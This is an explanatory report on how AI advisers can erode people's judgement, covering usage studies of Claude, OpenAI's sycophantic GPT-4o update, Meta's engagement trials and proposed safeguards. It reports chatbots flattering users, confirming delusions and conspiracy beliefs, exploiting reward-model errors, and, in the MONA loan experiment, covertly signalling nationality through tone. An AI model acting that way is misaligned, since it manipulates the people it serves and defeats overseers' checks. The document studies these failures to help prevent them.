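### When losing a skill costs little

Some lost skills hardly matter. Few people can work out a square root by hand. Drivers who use navigation systems may forget how to read a map, but they still decide where to go. The same objection applies to the experiments with fractions, since most adults can use a calculator. Liu and colleagues were more worried that people would give up sooner on hard problems, but their second experiment showed no clear overall difference in how often people skipped problems.

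A reader who has lost skill can still miss fewer serious faults than before if the system has improved enough. If only two of the forty memos have a serious fault and the company head catches 40 per cent of such faults, she misses about one, compared with the two she missed when she was more skilled and the memos were worse.

The comparison with calculators and navigation works because those tools are usually right and their mistakes are often easy to notice. A driver who ends up in the wrong town can tell that something went wrong without knowing how to read a map. The head of the pump company may not discover for years that a memo recommended the wrong factory site, so until then she has to rely on her knowledge of the business to judge the recommendation. Denton and colleagues argue that losing expertise to AI is a problem because people need that same expertise to supervise it.

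Their argument applies to some of her skills more than others. She can stop converting currencies by hand without becoming a worse judge of strategy, but if she stops forecasting demand, she no longer has her own figure to compare with the memo's. Still, managers have always judged work they could not do themselves, and Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether a specialist has to keep planning by hand to recognise a bad plan.

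It may be enough to practise the judgement without doing all the work. One physicist in their study started a weekly bet in which the team predicted what the AI's plan would look like before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. A company head could similarly write down which factory site she would choose before opening the memo. She would then have a record of what she thought without the memo, and most of these studies lack a record of that kind.

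## What records of real AI use show

Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations, along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which show how often people ask chatbots personal questions and whether they like the answers. The companies also run live trials in which different users get different versions. These trials show what a company considers when it decides which version to keep.

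In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They explain the three kinds of distortion with the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Her beliefs are distorted if a chatbot leads her to think the site is scrubland when it shelters endangered species. Her value judgement is distorted if she knows the facts but comes to rank economic needs above the forest, contrary to her own values. Her action is distorted if she wants to protect the forest but, short of time, sends in a chatbot-drafted comment that doesn't express her position. Distortion is narrower than influence, which also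 includes correcting someone's mistaken belief.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where distortion was very unlikely, such as most coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 conversations, or 7 per cent, remained. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for every kind of distortion. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild distortion of beliefs, and confirming a delusion as severe. The larger model also described what had happened in the flagged conversations, and the researchers read summaries of groups of similar descriptions.

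To check the model's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. The model gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is good agreement, but severe cases occur in only about one in a thousand conversations, and a sample of 50 is too small to show whether the model makes serious mistakes at a similar rate.

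Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even low rates add up. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

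The rate varies widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. In Anthropic's chart, the rate was about 1.2 per cent for business and finance and close to zero for software.

The low rate for business is only partly reassuring for the pump company. Under the rating model's instructions, help with ordinary reports and presentations counts as harmless unless the content involves values. Strategic goal-setting does count as a matter of values, so the model might flag a conversation in which the company head asked Claude to choose her firm's direction. But it would probably not flag forty accurate memos that never mention a sale.

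In flagged conversations that put users' beliefs at risk, Claude usually agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, most often about what another person thought or felt. In those that put users' actions at risk, it usually wrote a complete script. Relationships were the most common subject of these scripts, followed by careers. In one group of conversations, users got word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. Across all the flagged conversations, Claude seldom made things up. Users almost always asked for the verdict or the script, and few pushed back.

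### Potential and actual harm

All these rates measure the potential for harm, which Sharma and colleagues compare to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but this control harms the patient only if the doctor acts against their interests. Similarly, a script from Claude may say exactly what the sender means.

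Signs of actual harm were rarer. The user seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. The model flagged no cases of actual harm involving value judgements. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once (the summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me"). In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. Most of these people still held the beliefs.

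The researchers think the true rates are higher, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to tell the chatbot. But the records can't show that Claude caused the harm. A person going through a bitter separation might have sent an equally bad message without help, and there is no comparison group of people who went through the same thing without Claude.

The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time. If someone asks in March whether to retrain as a nurse and enrols in September, the record doesn't include the enrolment. To judge how AI affected a company's plan, researchers would need the plan itself and some idea of what it would have been without the AI.

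Dependence is hard to detect for the same reason. The rating model checked whether people said they struggled to cope without Claude, and it found severe cases in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. If the pump company's strategy staff stopped making forecasts but never said this was a problem, they would not be counted.

### A rise with several possible causes

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used about 564,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 to look for a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

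Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase continued over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have come more suddenly. Conversations on sensitive topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so this can't be the whole explanation either. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also raise the rate by making fewer basic mistakes, because if fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code, personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings.

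The researchers don't choose between these explanations, and the trend is weak evidence that Claude itself became more harmful. Anthropic says its newer models are less sycophantic.

### Flagged conversations get more approval

In the same rated conversations, 79.8 per cent of all ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern consistently across topics, so it is not merely a result of people rating personal chats more kindly than failed programs.

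Timing may explain part of the gap. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, while flagged conversations also became more common. More of the flagged conversations therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers did not adjust for this, but even if every flagged conversation had come from the month with the highest ratings, timing would have added only about four percentage points to the gap.

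Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues partly address this in their experiments on sycophancy, because they assigned replies at random. They found that people preferred the less helpful ones.

Approval fell below the baseline when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words and gone against their own values. This finding is partly circular, because the rating model often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to praise it. It is therefore only limited evidence that people correct their ratings once they learn how the advice turned out.

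People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave more thumbs-up than average. A developer who waited for a later rating would therefore detect the harm from the message that turned out badly, but not from the conspiracy theory. A false premise in a ten-year plan is more like the conspiracy theory. If a memo wrongly convinces the pump company's head that a rival is about to fail, she may rate it highly when she first reads it and again six months later. By then she has built a sales campaign on it, and the rival is still in business.

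### A preference model that does not penalise taking over

Developers don't usually train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a user inviting the chatbot to take over, for example by asking it to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model marked which replies supported the distortion. The researchers then took *N* of these replies at a time and kept the one the preference model scored highest. The larger *N* is, the more the chosen reply reflects what the preference model scores highly, so this method indicates what training would encourage without doing the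 training.

The share of replies that supported distortion changed little as *N* increased and selection became stricter. The researchers ran the same test with two artificial scorers, one that always avoided such replies and one that always picked them, and the real preference model behaved like neither.

Users rated flagged conversations higher than others, but the preference model did not strongly favour them, which is a better result than the user ratings alone would suggest. But if the reward is neutral on average, other influences on the chatbot determine its behaviour, as with the two memos that would both get an eight, where the score gives no reason to prefer either one.

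The replies give reason for caution about the test. In one example, a person with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten and asks the chatbot to just decide what to do. Both replies recommend eating first and then going back to the report. The first is worded as orders and scored 0.838. The second, which scored −0.139, adds that the person knows their own situation best and asks what seems doable. If these scores work like the scores in the earlier reward-model formula, the preference model predicts that people will choose the first reply about 73 per cent of the time.

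The marking model classed the first reply as disempowering, but telling a hungry person to have lunch seems to do little harm. The researchers acknowledge that the marking was noisy and that the model sometimes classed identical advice differently because of a phrase such as "you know best". The test may therefore have measured a bossy tone as much as a loss of judgement.

### Perhaps people want to defer

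Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the approval results may simply reflect people's wish to defer. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. People pay lawyers and accountants partly to avoid having to think about something, and someone who dreads writing a difficult letter may be glad to have it done. If so, the thumbs-up is a fair rating, and a chatbot that kept handing the question back would be tiresome. Anthropic likewise describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement to Claude, which goes along with it.

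If people are happy to delegate, they should still be content after living with the result. The users who regretted their messages count against this, but they are in the record because they came back to complain. Satisfied users had less reason to return. Interviewing users some months later could help settle the question.

Even if people chose to defer after careful thought, that would be a problem for the original safety claim. Barak and Edelman's division of work depends on people wanting to do the long-term planning. A company head who is content to let the memos decide has given up that role, even though the AI system hasn't failed.

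### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Claude study found what people approve of but did not retrain a chatbot on that approval. OpenAI did something close to that in spring 2025 and withdrew the updated chatbot within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

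Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest change could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from user ratings gives the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, then

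honest answer = 8(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 8 − 2*w*,

flattering answer = 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*.

Training favors the honest answer as long as the weight *w* is below 0.4. Raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change which answer training favors, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 does. A developer who tested each small increase separately could miss this.

OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

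| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Live trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good results. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

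By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. The problem may have started earlier. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes a post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The version OpenAI restored was itself an update from late March.

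OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

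The episode is the clearest public case of approval ratings helping to make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI changed several things at once and diagnosed the cause itself, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. OpenAI also did not report what users did with the advice, so the episode offers little evidence about effects on their plans.

The live trial failed as a safeguard because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had already trained the model to win. The fault came to light quickly after the release because extravagant flattery is easy to notice. If the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly less likely to mention unwelcome options, users would have seen nothing to complain about, and the expert testers might not have felt that anything was wrong.

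### How companies choose which version to keep

Releasing that update also meant choosing among versions. In simulations, this kind of selection can bring back long-term incentives that training on immediate reward leaves out. Whether this happens in practice depends on what companies measure when they choose.

OpenAI says its live trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The first two measure immediate approval. Usage patterns can cover a longer period, and OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how long they spend. OpenAI has not explained how much return visits affect its choice between versions.

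Meta has described its method in much more detail in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The final stage of training used a very short reward horizon. The model wrote the next reply in a fixed piece of conversation and was scored only on that reply. The score came mainly from a reward model that had learned from trained raters which replies were more engaging. For an earlier stage, the developers selected some of the example replies using predictions of whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes.

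They judged each new version over a much longer period. Randomly chosen users got it for seven days while others kept the old one, and the developers compared two measures. Breadth was the average share of periods during the week in which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. For either measure,

lift = 100 × (average with the new version / average with the old version − 1).

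Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. If people had been engaging in 25 per cent of periods, an 8.8 per cent gain would raise this to about 27 per cent.

The week-long trials also helped determine how Meta trained its models. The developers replaced one reinforcement learning method with another because the second produced more engagement in live trials. Individual replies earned no reward for bringing a user back later in the week, but the company kept the training method whose models did better over the week. This selection among versions, described by the company's own researchers, extends the effective horizon from one reply to at least seven days. Because each round of development builds on earlier ones, small gains can also accumulate over many months.

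Selection doesn't always reinforce what the training reward favours. In tests on users' conversations, the reward model scored replies from Meta's twelfth version higher than those from the previous one 70.7 per cent of the time, an unusually high figure. Yet in the live trial, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they trained later versions more cautiously. The live trial, which measured behaviour over a longer period, revealed the fault only because the fault reduced engagement.

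In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot lost much of its early advantage, so a company that tests for only seven days could keep a version whose appeal is about to fade. People may also want different things from a system that advises them on a factory than from Meta's characters, which are for entertainment and company.

Meta assigned versions at random, so these trials have the comparison group that the Claude study lacked. But they measure how much people use a product, and use, like renewals, can reflect either good advice or dependence. A vendor could ask some customers to work on a plan without the system and see how well they did, but neither OpenAI nor Meta lists such a test among the measures it uses to choose a release.

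## Proposed safeguards and how well they work

Developers training an AI adviser must decide how far into the future outcomes should count toward its reward. If only short-term outcomes count, training doesn't correct harm that appears later. Counting outcomes over a longer period means later harm lowers the reward, but it also lets the system increase its reward by changing how people judge what happened.

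Suppose the pump company's only supplier of castings is going to fail in the second year of the plan. The developer can train on the mark that the company head gives a memo on the day she reads it, or can add a second mark from two years later. Here are three possible memos, with invented marks:

| Memo | First mark | Mark after two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the supplier risk plainly | 7 | 7 | 14 |
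| Leaves the risk out | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Leaves the risk out and persuades her that any shortage would be her purchasing manager's fault | 7.5 | 8 | 15.5 |

Training on the first mark favours leaving the risk out. Training on the total removes that incentive but favours the blame-shifting memo, which does as much damage and also leaves her blaming the wrong person. A real system might never discover such a memo, and she might not believe it, but training on the total rewards it if it works.

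### Measuring effects over months

Denton and colleagues at Google want developers to study people over months or years and use the findings in training, alongside measures of immediate usefulness. Such studies could reveal dependence, which a rating of one answer can't.

Rewarding a system for longer-term results may not protect users without a better measure of whether they benefit, as happened with recommender systems. Platforms learned that clicks were a poor guide to what people wanted, so they began to optimise for long-term value. But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the service, which people also do when they are addicted to it.

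Denton and colleagues also name practical obstacles. Diary studies and panels that follow the same people are hard to run on a large scale. People's lives change for many reasons, so an effect is hard to trace to one feature of a chatbot. The results tend to arrive after the developer has finished the model. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 6,300 for an effect half that size. A developer could find that many chatbot users but would struggle to find that many companies writing ten-year plans. The chatbot would also be obsolete long before the plans succeeded or failed.

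Someone must also decide what counts as a good result. Denton and colleagues say developers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values, because what people want now may conflict with what is good for them later.

A more cautious approach is to test finished models in long studies but keep the results out of the training reward. If a developer chooses between two versions once a year, that choice adds at most one yes-or-no answer to the system's feedback, whereas training may use millions of ratings. With so little feedback from the studies, the system is unlikely to learn elaborate ways of steering people, although small effects could still build up over many releases. This approach would also improve the advice less than Denton and colleagues want.

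### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to give raters the benefit of hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a person or a model playing one receives advice and makes a decision. Another language model then simulates the result, and the rater judges the advice only after seeing that result.

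This changes whose forecast determines the reward. If *U* is how well things turn out for the user, then

rating at once ≈ the average *U* over the outcomes she expects after reading the advice,

rating in hindsight ≈ the average *U* over the outcomes the simulator produces.

An AI adviser can make a user's expectations too hopeful. Withholding the conversation from the simulator can protect its forecast from the same bias, so the adviser gains nothing by making the future sound better than it is.

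Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses. In the shopping test, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. When they trained a small chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. This chatbot falsely told one customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it. The version trained with hindsight said that none did.

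The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, which gave replies the models had written in advance. Buyers later learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it.

| Chatbot's training | First rating, out of 5 | Rating in hindsight | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

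The first ratings were nearly identical, so a company that compared the two chatbots by immediate approval would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Although the hindsight training covered only shopping, the chatbot also did better than the original model on a general test for made-up answers, and slightly better on one for sycophancy.

This is good evidence that hindsight reduces false claims about products, but a company's future is much harder to simulate than a fixed fact such as whether a product has 8K resolution. A simulator for the pump company would have to predict markets eight years ahead, and Barak and Edelman expect elaborate forecasts to lose most of their advantage at that distance. If the simulator overrated mergers, training would reward memos that led to mergers, so the adviser could learn to exploit errors in the forecasts even though it couldn't distort them.

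The rater has also read the advice, so she might see a simulated shortage of castings and still blame her purchasing manager, as the memo had led her to do. The shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, which suggests that raters may also not learn about the options they rejected. A simulation of the merger the rater chose would not show her how a sale would have gone, so she might never mark a memo down for leaving out that option. Liang and colleagues say that more complex decisions will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

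Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, object instead that Liang and colleagues address faults in a single answer, such as sycophancy, whereas rewards based on outcomes can bring back cheating that takes several steps. Their evidence comes from an experiment with artificial loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

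When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by the result of a fixed model's decision, the system learned to signal nationality through tone, and the fixed model responded to it. This is close to selective framing, and it appeared because the reward depended on what the reader did next. The researchers prefer to base approval on whether a plan looks sensible beforehand, and to use other methods against sycophancy.

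The experiment built a strong incentive into a two-step task, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary advice. Liang and colleagues tested separate consultations, not a long series in which early advice could prepare the reader for later advice. Neither method alone yet protects against both kinds of fault.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should limit how they do it. They extend Carroll and colleagues' model of a person whose standards can change. Their version adds the person's beliefs about the world and the way the system presents information and options, so it can represent selective framing and agenda-setting.

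Kanwal and Tran propose five limits, the most precise of which is a cap on total influence. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time *t*, π the system's policy, and π₀ a baseline for comparison. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = the distance between her expected θₜ under π and under π₀.

The system may use a policy only if

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*.

Suppose someone could measure the company head's liking for mergers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the memos raised it by one point a month more than her old consultants would have. With δ set at 5, the system would break the limit in the sixth month. Kanwal and Tran's formula limits the total distance from the baseline, although they describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. Limiting the distance is more useful against slow drift. The limit on the sum is harder to defend, because a one-point change that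 lasts five years uses up 60 points of *B* even if the change corrected a mistake.

Another limit would bar the system from leading people to outcomes they would regret, judged by the preferences they end up with. Bob would have no such regret once he believed in conspiracy theories, so the cap on influence would have to protect him. A limit on false beliefs would bar the system from increasing, on average, the factual errors that affect what people want. It would forbid a memo that wrongly describes a rival as failing, but it might not catch one that leaves out relevant facts.

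The other two proposals are that the system should avoid worsening conflicts between people's immediate wants and their deeper commitments, and that it should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. Keeping options open comes closest to protecting the company head from a narrow agenda, but Kanwal and Tran don't turn it into a precise limit.

Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and report no experiments. Nobody can observe θₜ directly, so a system would have to infer it from what a person says and does. Developers would also have to choose the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right one in education, and they accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already addicted. Their advice to apply stricter limits to systems with more influence is easier to adopt. For example, an adviser that writes every memo for a ten-year plan would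 need more scrutiny than a chatbot that suggests a recipe.

### Written rules for models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values behind the company's rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

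OpenAI's Model Spec describes a version of the horizon dilemma. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". But a model that privately decides what someone really wants also undermines that person's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants its models to point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, without acting as if people have already made the decisions the models predict they will eventually make.

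In one example, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes this assumption clear and lets the person correct it. In another, Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that someone who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view.

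Another example closely resembles Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order unhealthy food. If a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check first and order the cake if they confirm. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

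Anthropic guides its models with a written constitution, which thezvi describes as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A good character might help in situations that no rule covers, such as when a client has not thought of selling her company. But outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a specific rule than whether it has a good character.

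Either approach can leave slow effects uncorrected. Denton and colleagues point out that training on written principles still generally involves judging outputs in isolation. A checker would be more likely to notice an option missing from the pump company's memos if it read them together and compared them with a list of options from another source.

Rules also work only if models follow them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, already told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", yet the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out two months later. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites that update as an example of the significant gaps that remain. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that current models do not fully reflect the 2026 rules. A high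 score on a compliance test would be some reassurance that a model avoids lies and flattery, but a test that graded single answers would provide little evidence about what the model leaves out over several months.

### What users and companies can do

To protect her plan without waiting for a developer to change anything, the company head could write down her own options and a rough plan before she opens the first memo. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest this might help, because the AI's suggestions often reached writers before they had worked out what to say.

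An AI can still change the answers of people who first commit to their own, as it did in the pension and Nvidia experiments. Neither study compared these people with others who had made no first attempt, so committing first may still have weakened the AI's influence. A more certain benefit is that people can compare the final plan with their first list and ask why an item, such as a sale, is missing.

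Denton and colleagues mention evidence that people who keep control of the core ideas when working with AI still feel that the work is their own. But that feeling is a poor test of influence, since the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed also felt in full control.

She could also ask the system which options it rejected and why. This takes little effort and directly addresses agenda-setting, but the system can't list a sale as a rejected option if it never generated that option. It would be safer for someone else to draw up a list that includes selling, shrinking and changing nothing, and to ask for the best case for each. She should then repeat the question with the options in reverse order, because Romasanta and colleagues found that reversing the order changed GPT-5's recommendations. The trials of advice in Kenya, South Korea and the UK did not test whether asking for rejected options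 changes what people decide.

The evidence for using independent advisers is somewhat stronger. In the Nvidia experiment, executives who talked to one another became more accurate, though the result is based on only one share price. Krafton's chief executive had lawyers but ignored them, so an adviser also needs some power to slow the decision.

Asking several AI systems is less useful than it looks. Romasanta and colleagues found that seven leading models favoured the same side on most strategic choices, and models that learned from similar texts and similar ratings may well share other leanings. Suppose each adviser overrates a merger by 10 points on average and also makes a random error, typically of 20 points. If she averages the advice of *n* advisers,

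typical random error = 20/√*n*, while the shared lean stays at 10.

With four advisers the random error falls to 10 points, and with 25 it falls to 4. The more advisers she asks, the closer their average gets to the same wrong answer, and she may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Her consultants are not fully independent either if they use the same chatbots to write their reports.

Comparing the whole plan with the original every year can catch slow changes, like the shrinking research budget in the example, but this advice is based on reasoning, not a trial.

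She could get more direct evidence by withholding some questions from the system. Suppose she picks eight of the forty questions at random and gives them to staff who work without AI. If three of the forty answers suggest selling the business, and all three come from the staff, the chance of that happening by luck is

(8 × 7 × 6) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 0.6 per cent.

She would then have good reason to think the memos were narrowing her options compared with her own staff's advice. Eight answers would reveal only a large difference, but they would also give the staff practice at analysis, which might slow any loss of skill.

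All these checks take time that the system was supposed to save. A developer could build some of them into the product, for example by making the system ask users what options they have in mind before it suggests any. But if users find the question tiresome and give lower ratings, training on immediate approval will teach the system to stop asking it.
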